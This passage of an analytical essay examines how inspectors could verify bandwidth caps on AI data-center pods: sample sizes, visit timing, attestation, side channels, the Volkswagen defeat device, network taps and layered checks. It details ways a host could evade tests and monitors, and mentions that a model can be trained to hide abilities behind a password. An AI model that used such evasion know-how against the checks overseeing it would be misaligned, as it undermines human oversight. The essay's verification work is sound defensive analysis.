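Lucid Computing's design brief has figures for such a calculation. In its example, a run of about 10<sup>27</sup> operations would occupy about 440 of its 72-chip pods for three months if nothing restricted the connections between them. To train at that speed, a host would have to free that many pods from the cap. That is 4.4% of a fleet of 10,000 pods, a size Lucid also considers.

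| Pods in the fleet | Share that the run would occupy | Tests needed if one faulty pod is enough | Tests needed if two must be in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44% | 6 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 67 | 106 |
| 100,000 | 0.44% | 680 | 1,077 |

The table gives the number of pods to test for a 95% chance of catching a violation. The sample grows with the fleet because the violation stays the same size. A smaller violation needs a larger sample. A training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would occupy about 18 of these pods for three months, and a 95% chance of catching it in a fleet of 10,000 pods would require testing about 1,500.

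Rahman's figures suggest that Lucid may have overstated the speed of its pods by a factor of about two. If so, the large run would need about 980 pods, and 30 tests would be enough. The mistake would be harmless for this purpose, because it would make the inspector test more pods than necessary.

### Shavit's samples of chips

The precedent for this kind of calculation in AI is *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, in which Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are working on. Inspectors would examine the records of randomly chosen chips and check them against the training runs that the owner had declared. The share of the owner's chips that a run occupies is

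H ÷ (a × T × C),

where H is the number of operations in the run beyond the permitted amount, a is the number each chip performs per day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips. Shavit multiplies this share by the chance that a chip has recorded a fingerprint and puts the result in place of p.

For an owner of 100,000 H100s, a year-long run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 4% of the chips. Inspectors would have to examine 60 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching it within a month of its end. For a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, they would have to examine 771. Shavit also estimated that catching runs of that smaller size anywhere in the world would require 232 inspectors and the examination of about 232,000 chips a year, assuming a world total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors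 in 2021.

A host might try to avoid the sample by using fewer machines for longer. Shavit found that this barely helps, because a longer run passes through more rounds of inspection. Making the run a hundred times longer lowered the chance of detection by less than 5%. The same is true of broken limiters. If an inspector tests 67 of Lucid's 10,000 pods every quarter, a host has a 95.1% chance of being caught if it uses 440 uncapped pods for one quarter, and a 94.8% chance if it uses 110 for a year.

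Shavit's result fails when the inspector has to draw two pods from the same hidden network in one visit. With 106 pods sampled per quarter and tests only within the sample, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching the 440-pod run but only a 79% chance of catching the 110-pod run. A patient host therefore gains from stretching out the run, which is another reason to trace cables or to test each sampled pod against every other pod in the data center.

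A fingerprint stays on the chip, so an inspector can catch a training run that ended weeks ago. A speed test would miss that run if someone had since switched the limiter back to its slow position. Shavit suggested that some chips might go without fingerprinting if their connections were too restricted for large training runs, but left open how inspectors could confirm the chips' past connections.

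### Clustered faults and chosen hiding places

Accidental faults often come in groups. A bad update can disable every limiter in a maintenance batch, and a misconfigured switch can affect every pod connected to it. This grouping makes a sample much less representative if the inspector tests whole rows to save time, but not if the inspector draws each pod separately from the whole site.

At a site with 50 rows of 20 pods, an inspector who tests two complete rows chosen at random has tested 40 pods. If 100 of the site's pods are faulty and they are scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one is almost 99%. If the faulty pods fill five rows, the chance is 19%, because the pods in each row are then all faulty or all sound, and the inspector has in effect made two draws instead of 40. Plant-health inspectors have the same difficulty with pests that cluster, and *Methodologies for sampling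 of consignments*, one of the International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures, has a separate method for them.

The remedy is stratified sampling, in which the inspector divides the pods into groups and tests some from each. To catch batch faults, the inspector should group pods by what they have in common, such as the limiter's software version, the technician who installed it, or the switch above it. If an update has broken every limiter in a batch, testing one pod from that batch will reveal the fault. After finding one fault, the inspector should test the rest of the group.

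Deliberate violations are a separate reason to stratify the sample. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose the part of a verification system where detection is least likely, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors seldom visit a distant annex or avoid a noisy hall, a cheating host will put the uncapped pods there.

The IAEA's manual shows how to remove this advantage. Suppose the smallest violation that matters involves D pods, and the inspector tests the same share, 1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>, of every stratum. If the host puts D<sub>k</sub> faulty pods in stratum k, the inspector misses all of them with a probability of about β<sup>D<sub>k</sub>/D</sup>. The numbers D<sub>k</sub> add up to D, so multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about β that the inspector misses the whole violation, and the host gains nothing by spreading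 it out or concentrating it. In the manual's example, a thief divides 1,500 kg of uranium among seven strata in three ways, and the chance of escaping detection stays between 4.3% and 4.9%.

If a data center has 900 pods in its main halls and 100 in an annex, an inspector looking for 100 faulty pods would test 27 in the halls and 3 in the annex. The inspector would miss the faulty pods about 4% of the time if they were all in the halls, and never if they were all in the annex, since every pod there would be faulty. An inspector who has reason to suspect certain pods can test them too, as long as these tests don't replace any of the random ones.

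The largest strata are the data centers. Training at full speed needs fast links, so a host would probably keep the pods for a secret run in one building. Suppose the 10,000 pods are in twenty data centers of 500 pods each, and one data center holds all 440 uncapped pods. With two random tests in that building, inspectors would find an uncapped pod almost 99% of the time, but with 67 tests in other buildings they would find none. Inspectors therefore learn more by running a few tests at every data center than by running many tests at only a few of them.

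### How often to visit, and with how much notice

A violation can begin and end between two visits, so the inspector also has to sample dates. The chance of detection depends on how many pods the inspector tests while the violation is going on. If the secret run takes three months, the inspector can do the 67 tests in one visit during that time or spread them over several. If the inspector visits on a random date in each calendar month, at least two visits fall within any three-month run, so testing 34 pods per visit gives the same 95% chance.

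*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents in finance, compares schedules with the same total number of checks. Evenly spacing the checks keeps the longest gap as short as possible, but an agent that knows the schedule can time a violation to fall between checks. Inspecting a data center on a random date each month is a compromise. The host cannot predict the exact day, but the gap between visits can reach almost two months, and a host visited early in a month knows it will not be inspected again that month.

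A fixed yearly quota of visits creates the same problem on a larger scale. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies games in which an inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover, and the other side can count the visits already made. If an agreement allows four visits a year and the inspector uses the last one in August, the host knows that no one will visit for the next four months, which is long enough for Lucid's example run. In the game's solution, the inspector sets the odds of a visit in each period based on how many visits and periods remain. A simpler agreement could guarantee at least one visit every month and allow extra visits at any time.

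According to the IAEA, its standard agreement requires nuclear inspectors to give at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. The agency may make some routine inspections without notice. When inspectors are already visiting a site, two hours' notice can be enough for extra access to a place on it, or less in exceptional cases.

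These periods suit materials that are slow to process. The IAEA estimates that a country would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A large training run is also slow, but a host could hide one from a speed test by moving a limiter's switch in seconds or unplugging a cable in minutes. A day's notice would let the host restore the cap on hundreds of pods, so an agreement on bandwidth should allow visits with no more notice than it takes to get through the gate.

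Two other IAEA practices would transfer well. Operators of plants that make nuclear fuel regularly deposit operating data in a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors check the deposits during short-notice visits on random dates. A data center could deposit its list of pods, switch positions and loading windows every day, before anyone there knew of a visit. The agency also inspects several facilities at the same time, so that a country cannot move material from one to another and have it counted twice. Simultaneous visits would also keep staff at the first data center inspected from warning the others.

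Frequent visits to every site would take a lot of work. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. Monthly visits would be about five times as frequent. But most conceivable agreements would cover far fewer large AI data centers than the IAEA has nuclear facilities to visit, and each visit might involve only a handful of pods.

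### The weeks after a clean test

When faults are accidental, a test that finds none remains informative for a while. If 1% of limiters fail each month and nobody repairs them, a site where every limiter worked in January will have about 3% of them faulty in April. The parties could estimate the failure rate from the first year of tests and then use it to choose how often to test.

A clean test is no evidence of what a host will do the next day. The only protection is the chance of another visit. Suppose visits come at unpredictable times, on average once every 30 days, and each is certain to expose a violation in progress. A host that lifts its caps the day after a visit has a 79% chance of avoiding detection for a week, a 39% chance for four weeks, and a 5% chance for 90 days. If each visit has only a 50% chance of exposing the violation, the 90-day chance rises to 22%.

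Random visits are therefore a reasonable defense against a long training run, but they work poorly against a short transfer because an inspector would almost never arrive while it was happening. In one hour at 400 Gb/s, a pod could send 180 TB, enough for more than 200 copies of Llama at 16 bits per parameter.

Whether 5% or 22% is low enough depends on the penalty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a standard rule from cryptography, that a party who needs to stay undetected will not cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a government would lose more than twice what it could gain, a 50% chance of detection is enough, which takes 16 tests instead of 67 in the fleet of 10,000 pods. But a government that expects a decisive advantage from a secret model might accept a much higher chance of being caught.

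Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from past arms control treaties that continuous monitoring should provide most of the verification, with inspections as a backup. For bandwidth caps, this means that traffic counters would keep running between visits, and the inspector would spend part of each visit checking a random sample of them.

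## Whether a host could appear slow only during tests

A speed test gives only a lower bound on what a link can carry, so it can't confirm that the link's maximum speed is below a cap. A reading of 1 Mb/s may mean only that something was slowing the link during the test.

Evaluators face the same problem when they test an AI model's abilities. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats a test score as a lower bound on those abilities. Users often discover further abilities after release, and a developer could train a model to hide some from anyone who doesn't supply a password.

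Other tests are harder to fake because the host passes by being fast, and it can't answer faster than its equipment allows. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), suggests asking a machine for random pieces of the data the host claims is in its memory. Fetching them from another machine takes slightly longer, so a quick answer is evidence that the data is there, though Cankaya knows of no demonstration that the timing can tell one server's memory from another's. A bandwidth test is easier to fake because the host passes by being slow, which any host can do on purpose.

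An inspector who concludes from slow results that the cap holds is relying on four premises:

- The software reported the speed truthfully.
- The tests covered every route by which pods can exchange data.
- The network was in its usual state during the tests.
- Nobody changed the network afterwards.

Published proposals do not appear to present the argument in this form, though they discuss most of the difficulties separately. The premises are usually true when the host is honest, so tests are good at catching accidents. But a host that trains in secret needs to make only one premise false for the argument to fail.

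### Software that runs on the host's machines

A benchmark on the host's machines depends on the host's operating system, network drivers and clock, and the host could alter any of these to produce a lower figure. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own monitoring prototype "trivially spoofable" for the same reason. They expect that an average developer could hide a violation without much effort, and that a state could do so even more easily. They think the prototype could be useful for building confidence within a single country but do not consider it ready for production.

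The best countermeasure is for inspectors to supply the devices at both ends of the test. The host's software then has no part in the measurement and can't misreport it. The host could still slow the traffic between the devices, so the reading would be accurate but might not reflect the interconnect's usual speed.

Some tests have to run on the host's own machines, especially those that look for connections between pods. The usual proposal for these tests is attestation, in which a chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key stored inside the chip. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list attestation as a stronger alternative to taking the host's word.

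The security record of such chips is mixed. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' security features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Some products have improved, and recent iPhones are much harder to break into than early ones. But manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

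A state that owns the machines has further advantages. Harack and colleagues write that, where the great powers are concerned, "unrestricted physical access to hardware undermines all potential hardware governance." They claim that nobody can guarantee a given state couldn't break a given chip, not that the state could.

The chips might also contain a flaw from the start. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore recommends that each side use devices it trusts and that the two sides compare their results.

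Attestation also has to cover the time between checks, since a host could load the approved software for a test and replace it later. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter inside the chip that records any period without approved software, or queries at random times that the chip has to answer quickly. Even if all this worked, attestation would only show that the agreed program ran, and a program that measures speed accurately will still report a slow speed if it sends its data by a slow route.

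### Routes outside the test

A fast path that the test traffic does not use does not affect the result. To rule one out, the inspector has to show that something does not exist, which Harack and colleagues describe as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can demonstrate a capability by using it, but it may have to provide a great deal of evidence of different kinds to show that it lacks one.

Harack and colleagues point out that the task is easier when a necessary input exists in a known, finite quantity. The more of the input the host can account for, the less remains for secret use. They are discussing computing power, but the same reasoning could apply to network ports. If every port in the building holds a declared cable or an inspector's seal, the host has nowhere to plug in an undeclared cable. This check does not cover ports hidden inside the equipment.

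MIRI's study of side channels, meaning unmonitored ways of getting data in or out, makes the most detailed case that inspectors can find hidden links too. It assumes that the host owns the building and is willing to hide hardware inside its servers, but must avoid discovery. Unlike an attacker in ordinary computer security, who can win with one successful attack, the host loses if inspectors catch it once, so every additional check raises its risk.

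The proposed defenses include a metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, filters on the power cables, and transmitters that jam hidden radio signals. Sensors monitor for unexpected signals, and guards, cameras and unannounced inspections protect the equipment. The parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks, and guards and inspections would cost extra. The study came from a three-week research sprint, and its author wants someone to build a prototype and attack it before anyone relies on the design.

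MIRI aims to limit hidden communication to a few kilobits per second. A bandwidth cap could tolerate more, because the agreement already lets each pod send perhaps 1 Mb/s. The fastest experiment with sound that the study cites sent about 17 Mb/s through a steel plate. That is well above such a cap, but only about a sixth of what Scher and Thiergart estimate a pod would need for low-communication training. Hidden optical fiber is a far more serious danger, since a single fiber can carry hundreds of gigabits per second.

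Inspectors could look for hidden fiber and the parts that send light through it by opening servers, comparing X-rays with images of a known-good machine, or taking some machines apart completely. MIRI's author is unsure whether even a complete teardown would be enough against a state that had tampered with the supply chain. At the study's price of $4 million per rack, destroying ten racks would cost $40 million. If one rack in ten contained hidden hardware, a sample of ten would have only a 65% chance of including at least one such rack.

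A data center is easier to inspect while it is being built. Baker and colleagues describe how the IAEA checks nuclear facilities for hidden rooms or pipes during construction. Inspectors could check a new data center's cable ducts in the same way, but in an existing building they would have to open floors and walls. Hosts may not object much to such visits. Harack and colleagues note that an inspector walking past AI racks learns little that is sensitive, unlike one walking through a factory for advanced weapons.

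### Volkswagen's emissions software

Even if the software is truthful and the inspector tests the right routes, the host could pass by slowing the network during the test. The car industry has a well-documented case of equipment that detected when it was being tested.

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in some diesel cars to detect emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during these tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, at up to 40 times the legal standard.

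The EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on September 18, 2015. The notice covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a release from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). In *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015), the EPA said company officials had since extended their admission to all the company's 3.0-liter diesels.

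Testing more cars would not have exposed the software, because every car would have passed in the laboratory. Testing more pods likewise won't expose a host that can close a fast path whenever a test begins. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a host is cheating with a tenth of its pods, and a 20% chance that a cheating host could disguise all of those pods during tests. After 29 clean tests, the chance that the host is cheating falls to 2.6%. After a thousand, it is still 2.2%, and further tests can't lower it because a host that can disguise its pods passes every time.

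Measurements outside the laboratory led to the discovery. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, researchers at West Virginia University worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation in 2014 to study emissions from cars in use. Their results raised questions about nitrogen oxides but did not identify the cause. The EPA and CARB demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration for certification tests only. The EPA then told manufacturers it would add checks for such software to its own testing (Vehicle Service Pros, *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*, 2015).

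A data center is a harder case than Volkswagen's diesel cars in three ways. Inspectors can't test a data center without the host's knowledge, whereas researchers can drive a car without telling its manufacturer. An uncapped link carries no suspicious traffic while the pods only serve models, but a diesel car pollutes whenever someone drives it. And US regulators could threaten Volkswagen with penalties, while no regulator has comparable power over a government.

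The inspector does have one advantage, because the parties to an agreement could let the inspector supply the limiter and the test devices. Volkswagen, by contrast, built both the engine and the system that controlled its emissions.

### Tests that are hard to recognize

Unannounced visits give the host less time to prepare, but they do not disguise the test. Once the staff have taken a pod out of service and loaded a benchmark, the host knows which pod the inspector will test and roughly when. That is enough warning if the host can slow the network in seconds.

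Tests during normal operation would give the host fewer signs that a test is under way. The inspector could leave test devices permanently connected on both sides of each limiter and have them exchange data at random times while the pod serves users. The devices would try to send more than the cap allows. If the limiter works, the test traffic and the users' traffic together will stay within the cap and its burst allowance.

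The host would have very little time to react. For example, a limiter might be set to 1 Mb/s and allow a burst of 7.5 MB. If a test sent 15 MB, an open 400 Gb/s link would deliver all of it in 0.3 milliseconds, while the limiter would pass less than 9 MB in the first ten seconds. The inspector could stop the test after those ten seconds. One such test every hour would use about 2% of the pod's capped capacity.

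To hide an open link, the host would have to tell test traffic from users' traffic as soon as it arrived. Encrypting both would make this harder, though the host might still tell them apart by the size and timing of the messages. These tests would also miss any path that avoids the limiter.

A power meter may be the closest equivalent to measuring cars on the road, because its readings depend on what the chips are doing. Training alternates between computing and synchronizing, which gives its power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter outside the chips. When a long training run is hidden among declared serving work, the detector catches most violations within a day, and it still works against many attempts to disguise the training. This result applies to synchronous training, in which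 the chips keep in step. Low-communication training may be harder to detect.

### After the inspector leaves

An accurate speed reading of a network in its usual state can be out of date the next day. Harack and colleagues warn that a host could easily reconfigure capped pods, so the pods would need comprehensive monitoring. With the limiter that Scher and Thiergart propose, someone only has to move a switch to lift the limit.

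One countermeasure is a limit that takes time and visible work to undo. A pod's outside connection could use ports that cannot physically exceed 1 Gb/s, with a limiter reducing the speed further to 1 Mb/s. Turning off the limiter would then give the host 1 Gb/s instead of 400 Gb/s. For anything faster, technicians would have to replace parts in every pod. If this took half an hour per pod, the 440 pods in Lucid's example of a large training run would require 220 hours of work.

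One drawback is that loading Llama into a pod would take nearly two hours instead of sixteen seconds. The slow ports would mainly prevent a sudden return to ordinary training and would do little to hinder low-communication training.

Software-based limiters are quicker to install but probably also quicker to change. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a prototype by Amodo, an engineering company, that uses network cards with their own processors to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays. A host that could reprogram the cards could lift the cap without changing any cables.

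Putting two limiters in series, one from each side, makes it more difficult for a host to appear slow only during tests, because neither side can raise the speed alone. The host may fear that the inspector's device will leak data. For monitoring devices, Cankaya addresses this with an optical splitter, which copies the light from one fiber into another so that the host can see everything the device sends. A simple splitter is made of fused glass and has no electronics that could conceal a flaw. The inspector's limiter could still cut off the pod, so the host would need a quick way to challenge or replace the limiter.

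Cameras can protect these devices between visits. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like those of the IAEA, which inspectors check on site. Data centers already use security cameras, but Baker and colleagues class them as a supplement because a determined host could get around them. Cankaya would also continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch, and the wiring of the inspector's equipment. Cameras miss changes to software settings, so they are most useful when somebody has to physically change the limit.

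### What network taps add

A network tap records traffic all year, so a host gains nothing by slowing its network only during tests. Cankaya's note on taps estimates their cost at different places in a data center.

| Place | What passes there | Cost as a share of the data center's |
|---|---|---|
| Outer boundary | Users' requests, answers and instructions from staff | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Models, datasets and saved training progress | About 0.3–0.5% |
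| Optical links between groups of chips | Gradients and intermediate results | About 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside racks | Exchanges between closely connected chips | No estimate |

Tapping traffic at a data center's outer boundary is cheap because little data crosses it. Cankaya calculates that about 600 Gb/s would enter and leave a data center with 200,000 chips. Parts to tap a hundred times as much traffic would cost about $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data center. The German stock exchange already uses this technology, with 60 devices that copy and time-stamp its network traffic, partly to meet legal requirements for evidence.

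But a tap at the outer boundary does not record traffic between pods, which is what a bandwidth cap restricts. Cankaya argues that perfect monitoring of the boundary would be enough in principle, because all instructions and results have to cross it. In practice, the host might disguise them. Taps between groups of chips would record the traffic between them directly, but could keep only random samples because the volume is so large.

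A cap would make complete recording much easier. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a 100 GB/s link would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. At 1 Mb/s, a pod would send about 4 TB in a year, which fits on a single drive. The inspector would need to handle the fast loading windows separately, since loading Llama once sends about 800 GB into the pod.

Taps, like speed tests, can miss data sent by another route. Cankaya lists "no bypass" as a requirement, so all traffic must pass through at least one tap, and names hidden channels as the most important unknown for taps at the outer boundary. Splitters work only with light, so they can't tap copper links. Cankaya expects copper taps to be expensive and to take at least a year to reach production. The problem grows as manufacturers connect more chips within a pod. Some of Google's pods contain over 9,000 chips, so a host could complete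 a large training run without sending data through a tap between pods.

### Combining imperfect checks

Two weak checks can be strong together. Harack and colleagues give the example of a host with a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another. If the checks are independent, it has a 1% chance of evading both.

A benchmark and a traffic counter that both run on the host's servers are not independent, because a host that controls those servers could defeat both. The chance of evading the pair might then be close to 5%. Combining a speed test with a power meter and a physical inspection of the cables is better, because each depends on different equipment.

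A host would need technicians and engineers to maintain a secret fast network for months, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs and interviews could expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, though they expect AI to reduce the number of people involved. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful that insiders would expose secret government projects, because a state can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest. They still think serious work could make rules on data centers verifiable within a few years.

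The risk of being discovered once might not deter a host. Cankaya points out that a state could build a replica of the inspected equipment, practice on it in private, and attempt only what had worked reliably there. Cankaya replies that the host would still have to defeat every layer of checks at once, every time.

The other objection is that a fast reading may be ambiguous, because the host can blame it on a malfunction. If other governments accept such excuses, being caught once does the host little harm. But if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, false alarms will destroy the agreement. Cankaya suggests using trials to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing beforehand on stages of investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice.

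If a test shows a speed above a bandwidth cap, the inspector could begin by asking the host to leave the pod untouched, repeating the test with the inspector's own devices, and examining the limiter. A broken limiter will usually still be broken an hour later, so a repeat test should also show a fast reading. If the fast reading disappears before anyone can repeat it, and no burst allowance or loading window accounts for it, the host would need to explain the change.
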